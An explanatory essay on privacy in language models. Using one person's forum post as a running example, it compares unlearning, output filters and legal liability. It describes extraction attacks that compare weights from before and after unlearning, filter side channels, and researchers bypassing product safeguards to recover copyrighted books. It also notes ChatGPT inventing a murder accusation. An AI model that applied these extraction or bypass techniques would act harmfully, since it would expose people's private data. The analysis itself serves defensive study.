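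Suppose the old model gives the next digit of Hanne's number a probability of 40%, and the new one gives it 10%, like every other digit. Wu and colleagues combine the two probabilities for each token as follows, where *w* controls how strongly to exaggerate the difference:

log p(new) + w · (log p(old) − log p(new))

Setting *w* to 2 raises the correct digit's probability to 80%. If the same happened for all eight digits, the chance of producing the whole number would rise from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 6.

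They tested the attack on a model fine-tuned on invented patient records, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attack recovered the rest of the record exactly in 14% of cases using the old model alone, in 21% using both models, and in none using the new model alone. Most of the exposure therefore came from the old model, but the deletion increased that exposure by half.

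The attacker needs both the old and new models' probabilities, and the beginning of the deleted text. An ordinary chat window doesn't show probabilities for every token, but anyone who has downloaded both versions of an open-weight model can calculate them. An attacker could also have saved the old model's probabilities from a developer's API before the deletion.

Hanne's best choice depends on the kind of model that contains her data. With a closed chatbot that shows only text, asking for erasure protects her from future users without giving them anything to compare. With an open-weight model, people may already have the old file. Her request would still protect her from people who download only the new version, but it would help anyone who has both versions and knows how her post begins.

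Wu and colleagues found no good defence. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated text as they deleted weakened the attack only slightly. Adding enough random noise during retraining largely removed the advantage of having both models, but left the new model hardly better than before any fine-tuning. Deleting many people's data at once didn't help much, because the amount of deleted text had little effect on the attack. Training the original model with differential privacy would limit what comparing the two models can reveal, but only as far as its guarantee covers all five copies of Hanne's post.

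Approximate unlearning can make deleted text easier to recover. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs the model's weights from before and after unlearning, but no knowledge of the deleted text. Approximate unlearning changes the numbers that represent the tokens in that text, which reveals roughly which tokens it contained. The attack then searches for fluent combinations of those tokens that the old model predicts much better than the new one. It reconstructed between 61% and 96% of the deleted TOFU samples word for word, depending on the model and the unlearning method. A search that used only the old model recovered at most 48%.

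This attacker wouldn't need to know that Hanne exists. The models in the experiment had just been fine-tuned on the deleted samples, though, and a forum post among trillions of other tokens would probably leave a weaker trace. A developer who keeps old versions for audits or in case an update fails should still guard them as carefully as the deleted data.

### Damage to information about other people

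Deleting one person's data can also damage the model's knowledge of someone else. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, explain that this can happen because a model's internal representations of different people, companies or groups can overlap, even when they have no obvious connection. The developer may not notice the damage, because the usual checks cover only the data named in the request and the model's wrong answers are often still fluent.

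Li and colleagues show that someone could exploit this to damage information about a target without ever naming the target, by requesting the deletion of carefully chosen other names. They propose a defence that identifies vulnerable entries before unlearning and repairs them afterwards, and report that it restores most of the lost knowledge without bringing back the deleted data. The defence works only for entries on the developer's list of those to protect. Private people are unlikely to be on that list, so another patient could end up with a false diagnosis because Hanne asked for erasure.

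### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the disappointment with unlearning comes from confusing removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of particular training data on the weights, with suppression, which aims to make particular outputs less likely. They classify most unlearning methods for language models, including model editing and further training of the finished model, as suppression.

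Achieving one of these aims doesn't guarantee the other. A model that no longer answers questions about Hanne may still encode her post, as Deeb and Roger's results suggest. Even without her post, a model can infer her illness from other patients' posts. In a similar example from Bogen and colleagues, the image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some people had shared their own photographs of the character.

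Deciding what to remove is also hard. A developer removing someone's photographs could delete only those that show the person alone, or also family pictures and pictures where the person is in the background. Similarly, Hanne's sister may have written about growing up with an epileptic sibling. If the developer removes only Hanne's own post, that account stays in the training data, but removing it too would erase something her sister may want to keep.

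The right method depends on the complaint. If Hanne objects to a company using her post without permission, only removal will resolve that, whatever the chatbot outputs. Suppression may be enough if she mainly wants strangers to stop calling. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases people really want suppression. They doubt that unlearning will improve much soon, and suggest that regulators judge whether a developer made a reasonable effort instead of expecting perfect results.

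### The defence of imperfect unlearning

Supporters can accept most of this criticism and still find unlearning useful. Most people who might see Hanne's number are ordinary users asking a simple question, and the standard tests suggest that unlearning works fairly well against such questions. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that making the information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety, even if it isn't completely removed. But they warn that researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists clever prompts.

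Unlearning also has two advantages over an output filter. Once the unlearning is finished, the developer can delete Hanne's details, whereas a filter would still need them. Unlearning also changes the weights themselves, so the change remains when somebody downloads the model and runs it without the developer's filters. That person can still undo it, either deliberately, with some effort, or accidentally, as with compression.

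The best answer to relearning is distillation, which means training a new model, the student, to match the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a student that started from random weights and learned from the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. This suggests that a model's old weights can retain knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs, and that a new student trained on those outputs doesn't receive it.

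In practice, nobody has a perfect teacher that never trained on the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the teacher first, and found that this was often enough. To save computing power, they also tried starting the student as a damaged copy of the teacher:

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

Here θ is the teacher's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the original to overwrite. A higher α made relearning harder but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

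Distillation worked less well when Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google. It made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general-knowledge test, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, because they distilled the model on very little text compared with its original training data.

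The experiments covered languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so it is uncertain how well distillation would remove one person's details. It might work, because a student model can't infer Hanne's number from general knowledge. If the teacher gives every digit the same probability, the student can't learn the number from its outputs. But the teacher's probabilities would have to be equal wherever the number appears in the text used for distillation, including in any copy of her post that the developer missed.

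Distillation costs 60% to 80% as much as retraining, which is far too expensive for a single deletion request. However, many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could apply all outstanding deletion requests to the large model just before doing so. Hanne would have to wait for the next small model, and users of the large one would still be relying on approximate unlearning.

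## The case for guarding the outputs

While Hanne waits for a cleaner model, the developer can stop the existing chatbot from giving out her number by checking its replies. Supporters argue that a phone number encoded in the weights harms nobody until someone reads it, so protection belongs where information reaches a person. Hamburg's data protection authority took a similar view in a July 2024 discussion paper. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the authority considers that language models themselves contain no personal data and focuses on the whole system's outputs.

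A developer can change a filter within hours, and the change applies to every user at once. The filter covers text that the chatbot has just found through a web search, which cleaning the training data cannot affect. It can also take the situation into account, allowing Hanne's phone number in a reply that formats her own CV but blocking it in a reply to a stranger who asks how to reach her.

### Four kinds of safeguard

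For refusal training, the developer collects requests such as "What is this woman's home address?", pairs each with a reply that declines, and trains the model to make that reply more probable. The examples must also include questions the model should answer, or it may refuse even ordinary questions about presidents. A model trained this way can decline requests worded in ways nobody anticipated, and can consider the reason a user gives. But it usually can't check the reason, so an abusive former partner can claim to be a worried brother. Refusals are also inconsistent. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and then fulfilled the same request later.

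A blocklist is a list of names, numbers or other details that software looks for in each reply. It reliably catches the exact forms on the list. Scrambling Hanne's number on the list would hardly protect it, because anyone who obtained the list and the scrambling method could try all 100 million eight-digit numbers.

Output matching compares replies with the training data, so nobody has to complain first. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a version called MemFree that works like this:

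1. The model proposes the next token.
2. The software takes the last ten tokens, including the proposed one, and looks for that sequence in an index of the training data.
3. If the index contains the sequence, the software sets the proposed token's probability to zero and the model chooses another.

The index is a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally reports one that isn't there. It took 1.6 gigabytes for the 800-gigabyte Pile. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. That index would have left out Hanne's post, which has five copies. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes, which a large company could easily handle.

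This method is poorly suited to catching phone numbers, even with a full index. Eight digits usually take up fewer than ten tokens, so if the model puts Hanne's number in a new sentence, the last ten tokens may match nothing in the training data. The filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, looks for overlaps of roughly 150 characters, far longer than any phone number.

Classifiers for personal data avoid this problem because they can recognise a phone number without having it on file. Developers can use the same detectors that clean training data, or have a second language model judge the whole conversation. But a detector that missed an unusual name in the training data will probably miss it in a reply too, so using it twice gives less protection than two independent checks would. A detector also can't tell from the digits whether a phone number belongs to a patient or a pharmacy.

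### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that even asking ChatGPT to read the name backwards produced the error.

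OpenAI didn't explain the list, but some of the names have likely explanations. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed corporate misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica suggests that this may have been the first block on a name. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI simply blocked his name, but acknowledges that explanations of the list are speculation. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked for a block.

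The block on "David Mayer" affected everyone with that name, including a theatre professor in Manchester described in The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024). A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias, which disrupted the professor's travel, payments and letters until his death in 2023. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's block was related to the professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

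Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list, and that a website could include a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading the page. Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to allegations of sexual harassment, objected that it had defamed him and then "effectively erased" him.

OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within about a week of the first reports, which supports the claim that filters are quick to change. Other names stayed blocked, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. The filter also covered only the ChatGPT app. Ars Technica found that the names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to access its models.

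If OpenAI blocked Hanne's full name, other women with that name would lose access to ordinary help, and a reply that described her illness without naming her would still get through. Blocking only her phone number would be much less disruptive. A name block can also draw attention to the person it is supposed to protect. That happened here when users compiled a list of blocked names by trial and error and journalists then looked into each person's history.

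### Near copies

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, using passages from the Pile. The filter prevented every exact copy of the sequences in its index and made the output much less similar to the originals on average, even for larger models and frequently repeated passages. But some replies were so close to the original that a reader would consider them copied. In these, the model had changed the spelling, punctuation or spacing, or swapped "and" for "&", and then continued the memorized text.

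Many of these failures were lists of numbers, so MemFree may also fail to protect phone numbers and account details. If it blocks the next digit of Hanne's number, the model might insert a space and then give the correct digit. The model might also choose a wrong digit, which protects Hanne but could direct her callers to a stranger.

To estimate how much exact matching misses, Ippolito and colleagues also counted output from unfiltered models as memorized if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, this doubled the amount of memorized text they found. They warn that the threshold is arbitrary and may count some passages as memorized that a human reader would not.

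Copilot's filter failed in similar ways. It blocked a famous piece of code from a video game but let the same code through when the request was in a slightly different style. It also let through memorized text with small errors or changed capital letters, even when nobody was trying to get round it. A looser filter would catch more of these near copies, but it would also block more harmless text. No developer can list every rewording in advance.

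### What a filter's behaviour reveals

A filter that blocks training data also reveals what is in the training data. If it blocks every sequence from the training set, any sequence it lets through was not in that set. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) used this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* to test whether particular texts were in a model's training data. They tested Copilot on code added to a popular project at different times. The filter blocked some of the older code but none of the code added after October 2021, which is probably when the collection of training data ended.

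They then showed that someone could recover a secret from the filter even if the model had never memorized it. They added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to a filter for GPT-Neo without training the model on them. By observing what the filter blocked, they recovered about 90% of the keys, one token at a time, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries per key. The success rate was almost the same for models with 125 million and 2.7 billion weights, as expected if the information came from the filter.

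If the filter's behaviour confirmed each of Hanne's eight digits separately, an attacker would need at most 80 guesses, ten per digit, far fewer than guessing the whole number at once could take. The attacker would also have to know the words before her number, and the filter would have to check outputs against the whole training set. Debenedetti and colleagues knew of only one widely used filter of that kind, Copilot's. A classifier that blocks all private phone numbers, real or invented, would not reveal which ones were in the training data.

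Differential privacy does not prevent this leak, because its guarantee covers the weights and not a filter built from the same data. Adding such a filter to VaultGemma would leave the whole system without a guarantee. Deduplicating the data before private training can cause a related problem. If an attacker can plant near-copies of an item, the presence of that item determines whether many of the copies survive deduplication. In a test with small images, the nominal ε was 3, but the ε for the whole process was at least 22. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving repeated data in is riskier.

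Monitoring users can also leak data. Some proposed filters compare queries across all accounts, so that an attacker can't escape notice by using several accounts. In an experiment with one such filter for an image classifier, submitting a picture revealed with perfect accuracy whether another user had already submitted it. A similar filter on a chatbot might reveal what other people had asked about Hanne.

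### Books recovered from four products

In the most thorough published test of deployed safeguards, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Eleven of the books were under copyright in the United States. The researchers gave each product a short passage from the beginning of a book, and if it continued with roughly the right text, they kept asking for more.

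They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as the book, so the results probably understate how much text they extracted. The table shows their best single run with each product for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Product | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
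|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening passage without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed theirs, which for *Harry Potter* took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off Gemini's replies after several requests in early trials, but the researchers found settings that avoided it.

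GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it had memorized more than that. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and repeated requests that it had refused.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of four books, two of them under copyright, but extraction of one novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step with all four products. Extraction also failed at that step for a novel published in July 2025, which Ahmed and colleagues included as a control because the models were very unlikely to have trained on it. They used different settings for each product and warn against using these results to rank the products.

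They notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### From famous books to one person's data

These results show that a commercial product can output long memorized texts despite its safeguards. They are much weaker evidence about whether it can output Hanne's post, because the model must first have memorized it. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorized heavily, and the books are available in several common training collections. A forum post with five copies is much less likely to have been memorized. The experiment is more relevant to people whose details appear on hundreds of pages.

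In other ways a book is harder to extract than a phone number. A filter has hundreds of chances to interrupt a novel, and a single refusal can end the attempt, whereas a phone number fits in one short reply. Filters that look for long copied passages would probably miss a phone number. But a developer may train its model to refuse requests for private phone numbers more firmly than requests for fiction. The experiment did not test requests for phone numbers, so its extraction rates for books can't be converted into rates for personal data.

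### Statements that no dataset contains

The strongest argument for checking outputs concerns false statements. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Euronews (2025) reports that ChatGPT invented the story but correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says that some people think there is no smoke without fire.

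A curator could not have removed the accusation from the training data, because presumably nobody had written it. Unlearning methods only work on text that was in the training data, and differential privacy may make such false claims more common. Further training could change the answer to one question, but the model might invent something else when the question is worded differently. Only a check on the reply can catch a new false statement before someone reads it.

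A filter for false accusations is harder to build than a phone number detector, because a false accusation can look just like a true one. A developer could automatically block any serious accusation against a named person unless the chatbot had found a reliable source, but this would also block true statements about convicted criminals when the search found nothing. A blocklist is simpler, but it helps only after the victim has discovered the problem.

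The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, and the case is now before the Irish regulator. In its complaint (noyb, 2025), the group relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate and stresses that Holmen has never been accused of a crime. According to BGR, a technology news site, noyb wants OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Holmen has also called for a fine.

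ChatGPT had already stopped producing the story by then. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb attributes this to an update that lets ChatGPT search the web when someone asks about a person. OpenAI likewise replied that the answer came from an older version without web search. The weights did not need to change for the answer to improve, as supporters of guarding the outputs would predict.

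Noyb and Holmen are not satisfied, because the false information may still be in the model. Noyb argues that a company can't just "hide" false information from users while continuing to process it internally. If the model made up the accusation anew each time, there may be no stored statement to delete, only a tendency to fill gaps with plausible inventions. The objection still matters in practice, because the same model could produce the story again in a product without web search.

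### Raising the cost

Supporters of output filters can concede that they leak and still argue that the filters only need to make extraction more trouble than it is worth. Nobody would spend $120 extracting a slightly flawed copy of *Harry Potter* when a bookshop sells a perfect one for much less. Extracting Hanne's number also makes little sense while her post is online, because a search engine will find it faster. But if the post has gone offline, the chatbot may be the easiest remaining source, and a stalker might be willing to pay $120 to get the number from it.

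The case for output filters is strongest for ordinary users, who ask a plain question and give up after a refusal. Even a mediocre filter prevents most accidental disclosures to them, and they are by far the largest group.

How well a filter stops a persistent user depends on how it fails. Suppose the model would give Hanne's number in one reply out of 100 and the filter catches 99% of those replies. If its misses are random, the user needs about 23,000 tries for a 90% chance of getting the number, up from about 230 without the filter, which gives the developer time to notice the account and close it. But if the filter always misses numbers written out in words, a user who asks for that format still needs only about 230 tries.

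An output filter hinders a customer who fine-tunes the model only if the developer also applies it to customers' private models. OpenAI's name blocks did not even cover its ordinary API.

For the weight holder and the version comparer, filters add no cost at all, and refusal training adds little.

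## The case for legal liability after the fact

None of the technical layers protects Hanne completely, so supporters of legal liability argue that lawmakers should stop looking for the right layer and make whoever chooses the layers pay when those layers fail.

A developer knows roughly what each safeguard costs and how much it damages the product, while a legislator knows very little about either. If the developer has to pay for every leak, it has a reason to find the cheapest combination that prevents most of them, and to switch when a better method appears. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the general argument that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For leaks from a model, that is usually the developer, since the person whose data leaks can't edit the training data or even see it.

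### What a developer expects to pay

The threat of a sanction matters to a developer roughly in proportion to its expected cost:

expected cost = chance of detection × chance that the sanction stands × size of the sanction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot harms 1,000 people a year by disclosing their personal data, and that the harm averages €5,000 per person, or €5 million in total. Better masking and a better filter would cost €2 million a year and prevent 80% of the harm, or €4 million. A developer who had to pay for all the harm would buy both.

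Suppose instead that the developer faces only a fine of €20 million, with a 10% chance that a regulator detects the leaks and a 60% chance that a court upholds the fine. The expected fine is €1.2 million. If the safeguards reduce it by 80%, they save the developer €960,000, less than half their cost. The table shows what would change the developer's decision.

| Scenario | Detected | Stands | Fine | Expected cost | Saved by the safeguards |
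|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | €20m | €1.2m | €0.96m |
| Every fine stands | 10% | 100% | €20m | €2.0m | €1.6m |
| More detection | 21% | 60% | €20m | €2.52m | €2.02m |
| Larger fine | 10% | 60% | €42m | €2.52m | €2.02m |

A larger fine can make up for poor detection only to a point, because the GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the chance of detection were 0.5%, the fine would have to be about €833 million, which the GDPR allows only for companies with a turnover of nearly €21 billion or more.

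The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the risk that a regulator suspends the product. For a large company, any of these could matter more than the fine.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The most important test of fines so far began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed people the titles of other users' conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The bug was in the software around the model, but it led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to investigate how the model was trained too.

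On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes, including an information campaign in the Italian media. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a second campaign of six months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes this as the first fine under the GDPR for generative AI.

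Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's appeal, lists the charges. The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, publishing an inadequate privacy policy, lacking age checks and not running the first campaign. It also found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training on personal data before training began. The last charge is the most relevant to Hanne because the GDPR requires a controller to demonstrate that it complies, so the Garante didn't have to extract anyone's data from the model.

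The main question in OpenAI's appeal was which country's regulator could act. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened formal proceedings, but it did not reach a decision for almost nine more months.

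The Garante had sent the continuing infringements to Ireland, but argued that it could still punish those that had ended before that date. On 18 March 2026 the court rejected this argument and annulled the whole decision. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion is mainly about continuing infringements. The court replied that the opinion is not limited to them, and that a judge should not have to examine the infringements to decide which authority is competent. It added that other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

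The court did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful or the fine was proportionate. OpenAI did not have to pay during the appeal because the court had suspended the fine in 2025 in return for a guarantee of the full amount.

It is uncertain how much of the case Ireland can take over. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to deal with all the original charges. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. The failure to report the breach is the clearest example, since the 72-hour deadline passed before the Irish subsidiary existed. If they are right, no authority can now punish that failure.

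They warn that other companies could benefit in the same way. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by getting a subsidiary recognised just before the first fine. It could then escape punishment for the launch, though it would still be open to a new case about anything it went on doing, such as offering a model that still leaks.

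A single judge at first instance issued the judgment. In June 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no step after the annulment.

### The enforcement record

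Christakis reviewed the results of Europe's first investigations into ChatGPT in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened cases in 2023. None of them has published a final decision about the launch period, although a representative of one authority told him after the Italian fine that its own decision was ready. The Italian fine was the only such decision, and its annulment left none in force.

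That tally covers only November 2022 to March 2023. In July 2026 the Garante fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports failings in its privacy notice and its protection of minors, among others. European regulators can impose far larger fines. In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta €805 million because the Facebook app had accessed photos on Android phones without consent, according to Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026). That case did not concern AI training and rested on an Italian rule about information stored on people's devices, to which the GDPR's one-stop-shop does not apply.

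GDPR enforcement in general is also less certain than the headlines suggest. PPC Land cites figures showing that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, and that courts have annulled or are still considering nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018. The first figure includes many minor complaints, so it does not measure the chance of punishment for a serious leak. Some of the contested fines will survive, and even if none did, about 60% of the money would stand, as in the invented example.

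A regulator can prove an infringement and still have its fine annulled. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court largely upheld the findings against Amazon over targeted advertising but annulled its €746 million fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. In Italy, sanctions may be becoming more likely to stand. Three Court of Cassation rulings have clarified the deadlines in proceedings by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and strengthened its position, according to imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026).

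### Compensation for the person harmed

A fine goes to the state. To get money herself, Hanne would have to sue under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, restated in March 2026 that a claimant must prove that somebody infringed the GDPR, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the infringement caused it.

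The damage can be slight, because national courts are not allowed to set a minimum level of seriousness. Losing control of one's data can count as damage even if nobody misuses it, but the claimant has to show actual damage beyond the infringement itself. Fear of future misuse counts only if it is well founded. In an earlier case, a job applicant sued after details of his failed salary negotiations reached a third party. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the court ruled worry or anger can also count, if the claimant proves they felt it.

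Hanne could prove damage fairly easily if strangers were calling her. Causation would be harder to prove, because a caller may have found her number through a search engine, or the chatbot may have guessed it. The developer might also argue that she caused the damage herself by publishing the number. The CJEU accepts that a claimant's own conduct can break the causal link, but only if it was the determining cause. The claimant in that case had signed up for a company's newsletter and then asked what data it held about him, which the company said he did to manufacture a claim. Hanne's position is much better, because she wrote her post to reach other patients.

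The same judgment helps people who don't yet know whether a company has their data. If a developer unlawfully refuses to tell Hanne what it holds about her, she can claim compensation for damage caused by the refusal, without showing that a model leaked anything.

German courts differ in emphasis on data that is already in circulation. According to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), the Federal Court of Justice confirmed in November 2025 that loss of control alone counts as damage, in a case about a music service's user data that appeared on the darknet. But the law firm Freshfields (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling in which a German appeal court found no loss of control where the data was already public. Developers who scrape the web will rely on the second ruling. It should help them less against someone who has deleted the original, or whose details somebody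 else posted.

The likely payments are small. A European court awarded €400 to a man whose data the European Commission had unlawfully sent to the United States, and the case is under appeal, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. If all 1,000 people in the invented example received €400, the developer would pay €400,000, a fifth of what the safeguards cost. Most would probably never sue. Awards can be much higher where the harm is serious and well documented. JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure* describes a claimant who lost the offer of a professorship and had medical evidence of harm. Both cases were against EU bodies, which are subject to separate rules, so they are only a rough guide.

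Courts can't raise damages under Article 82 of the GDPR to deter developers, because the article is meant to compensate, not punish, as DAC Beachcroft explains. Fault can increase a fine but not damages, so a serious infringement may still lead to a small award, according to Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages*.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a sanction whose cost depends on the value of the model. In three settlements, it required companies to delete models or algorithms as well as the data behind them:

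- Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid $1.5 million.
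- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed in 2023 to delete images and the algorithms developed from them, and to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

Ordering a company to delete its model avoids the problems of unlearning, since a deleted model can't relearn anything. It also prevents the company from keeping the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. A developer that spent €100 million on a model would lose far more than Everalbum did, so even a small chance of such an order could justify cleaning the data before training.

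But none of these cases involved a large language model, and because all three companies settled, no court had to decide how far the remedy can go. Judges may hesitate to destroy a model with hundreds of millions of users because it memorized some phone numbers. Under its general powers, the FTC also has to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, not just a leak, and a developer that copied Hanne's public post never promised her anything. She can complain to the FTC but can't make it bring a case. If the model is open-weight, the order will not delete copies other people have downloaded.

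### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would solve several of Hanne's problems if they applied to her.

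The EU Product Liability Directive mostly does not cover disclosures of personal data by a language model. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of private data, but disclosing a phone number does not corrupt it. Under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a privacy infringement should not trigger liability by itself. Other claims, such as those under Article 82 of the GDPR, remain available.

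Hanne might still have a claim if the disclosure caused a medically recognised psychological illness. She would have to persuade a court that a chatbot revealing private phone numbers is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover some open-weight models.

### Acting before a leak

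One objection is that money cannot undo a disclosure. Hanne could replace a leaked phone number, but no payment would make her employer forget that she has epilepsy. Supporters reply that liability should prevent most leaks, because developers respond to the threat long before anyone sues.

There is good evidence that legal pressure changes what developers do. Cross-Border Data Forum recounts that within weeks of Italy's temporary ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after talks with the Irish DPC. When it went ahead almost a year later, it had made objecting easier and added safeguards, including removing identifying details from the data and filtering outputs. So Meta responded to pressure by combining two technical layers, much as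 supporters of liability would expect.

The latest example is from 4 December 2026. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages they would obtain when users connected AI agents to their e-mail or messaging accounts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), they have now committed not to. This commitment also protects people who wrote to one of those users without knowing about the agent.

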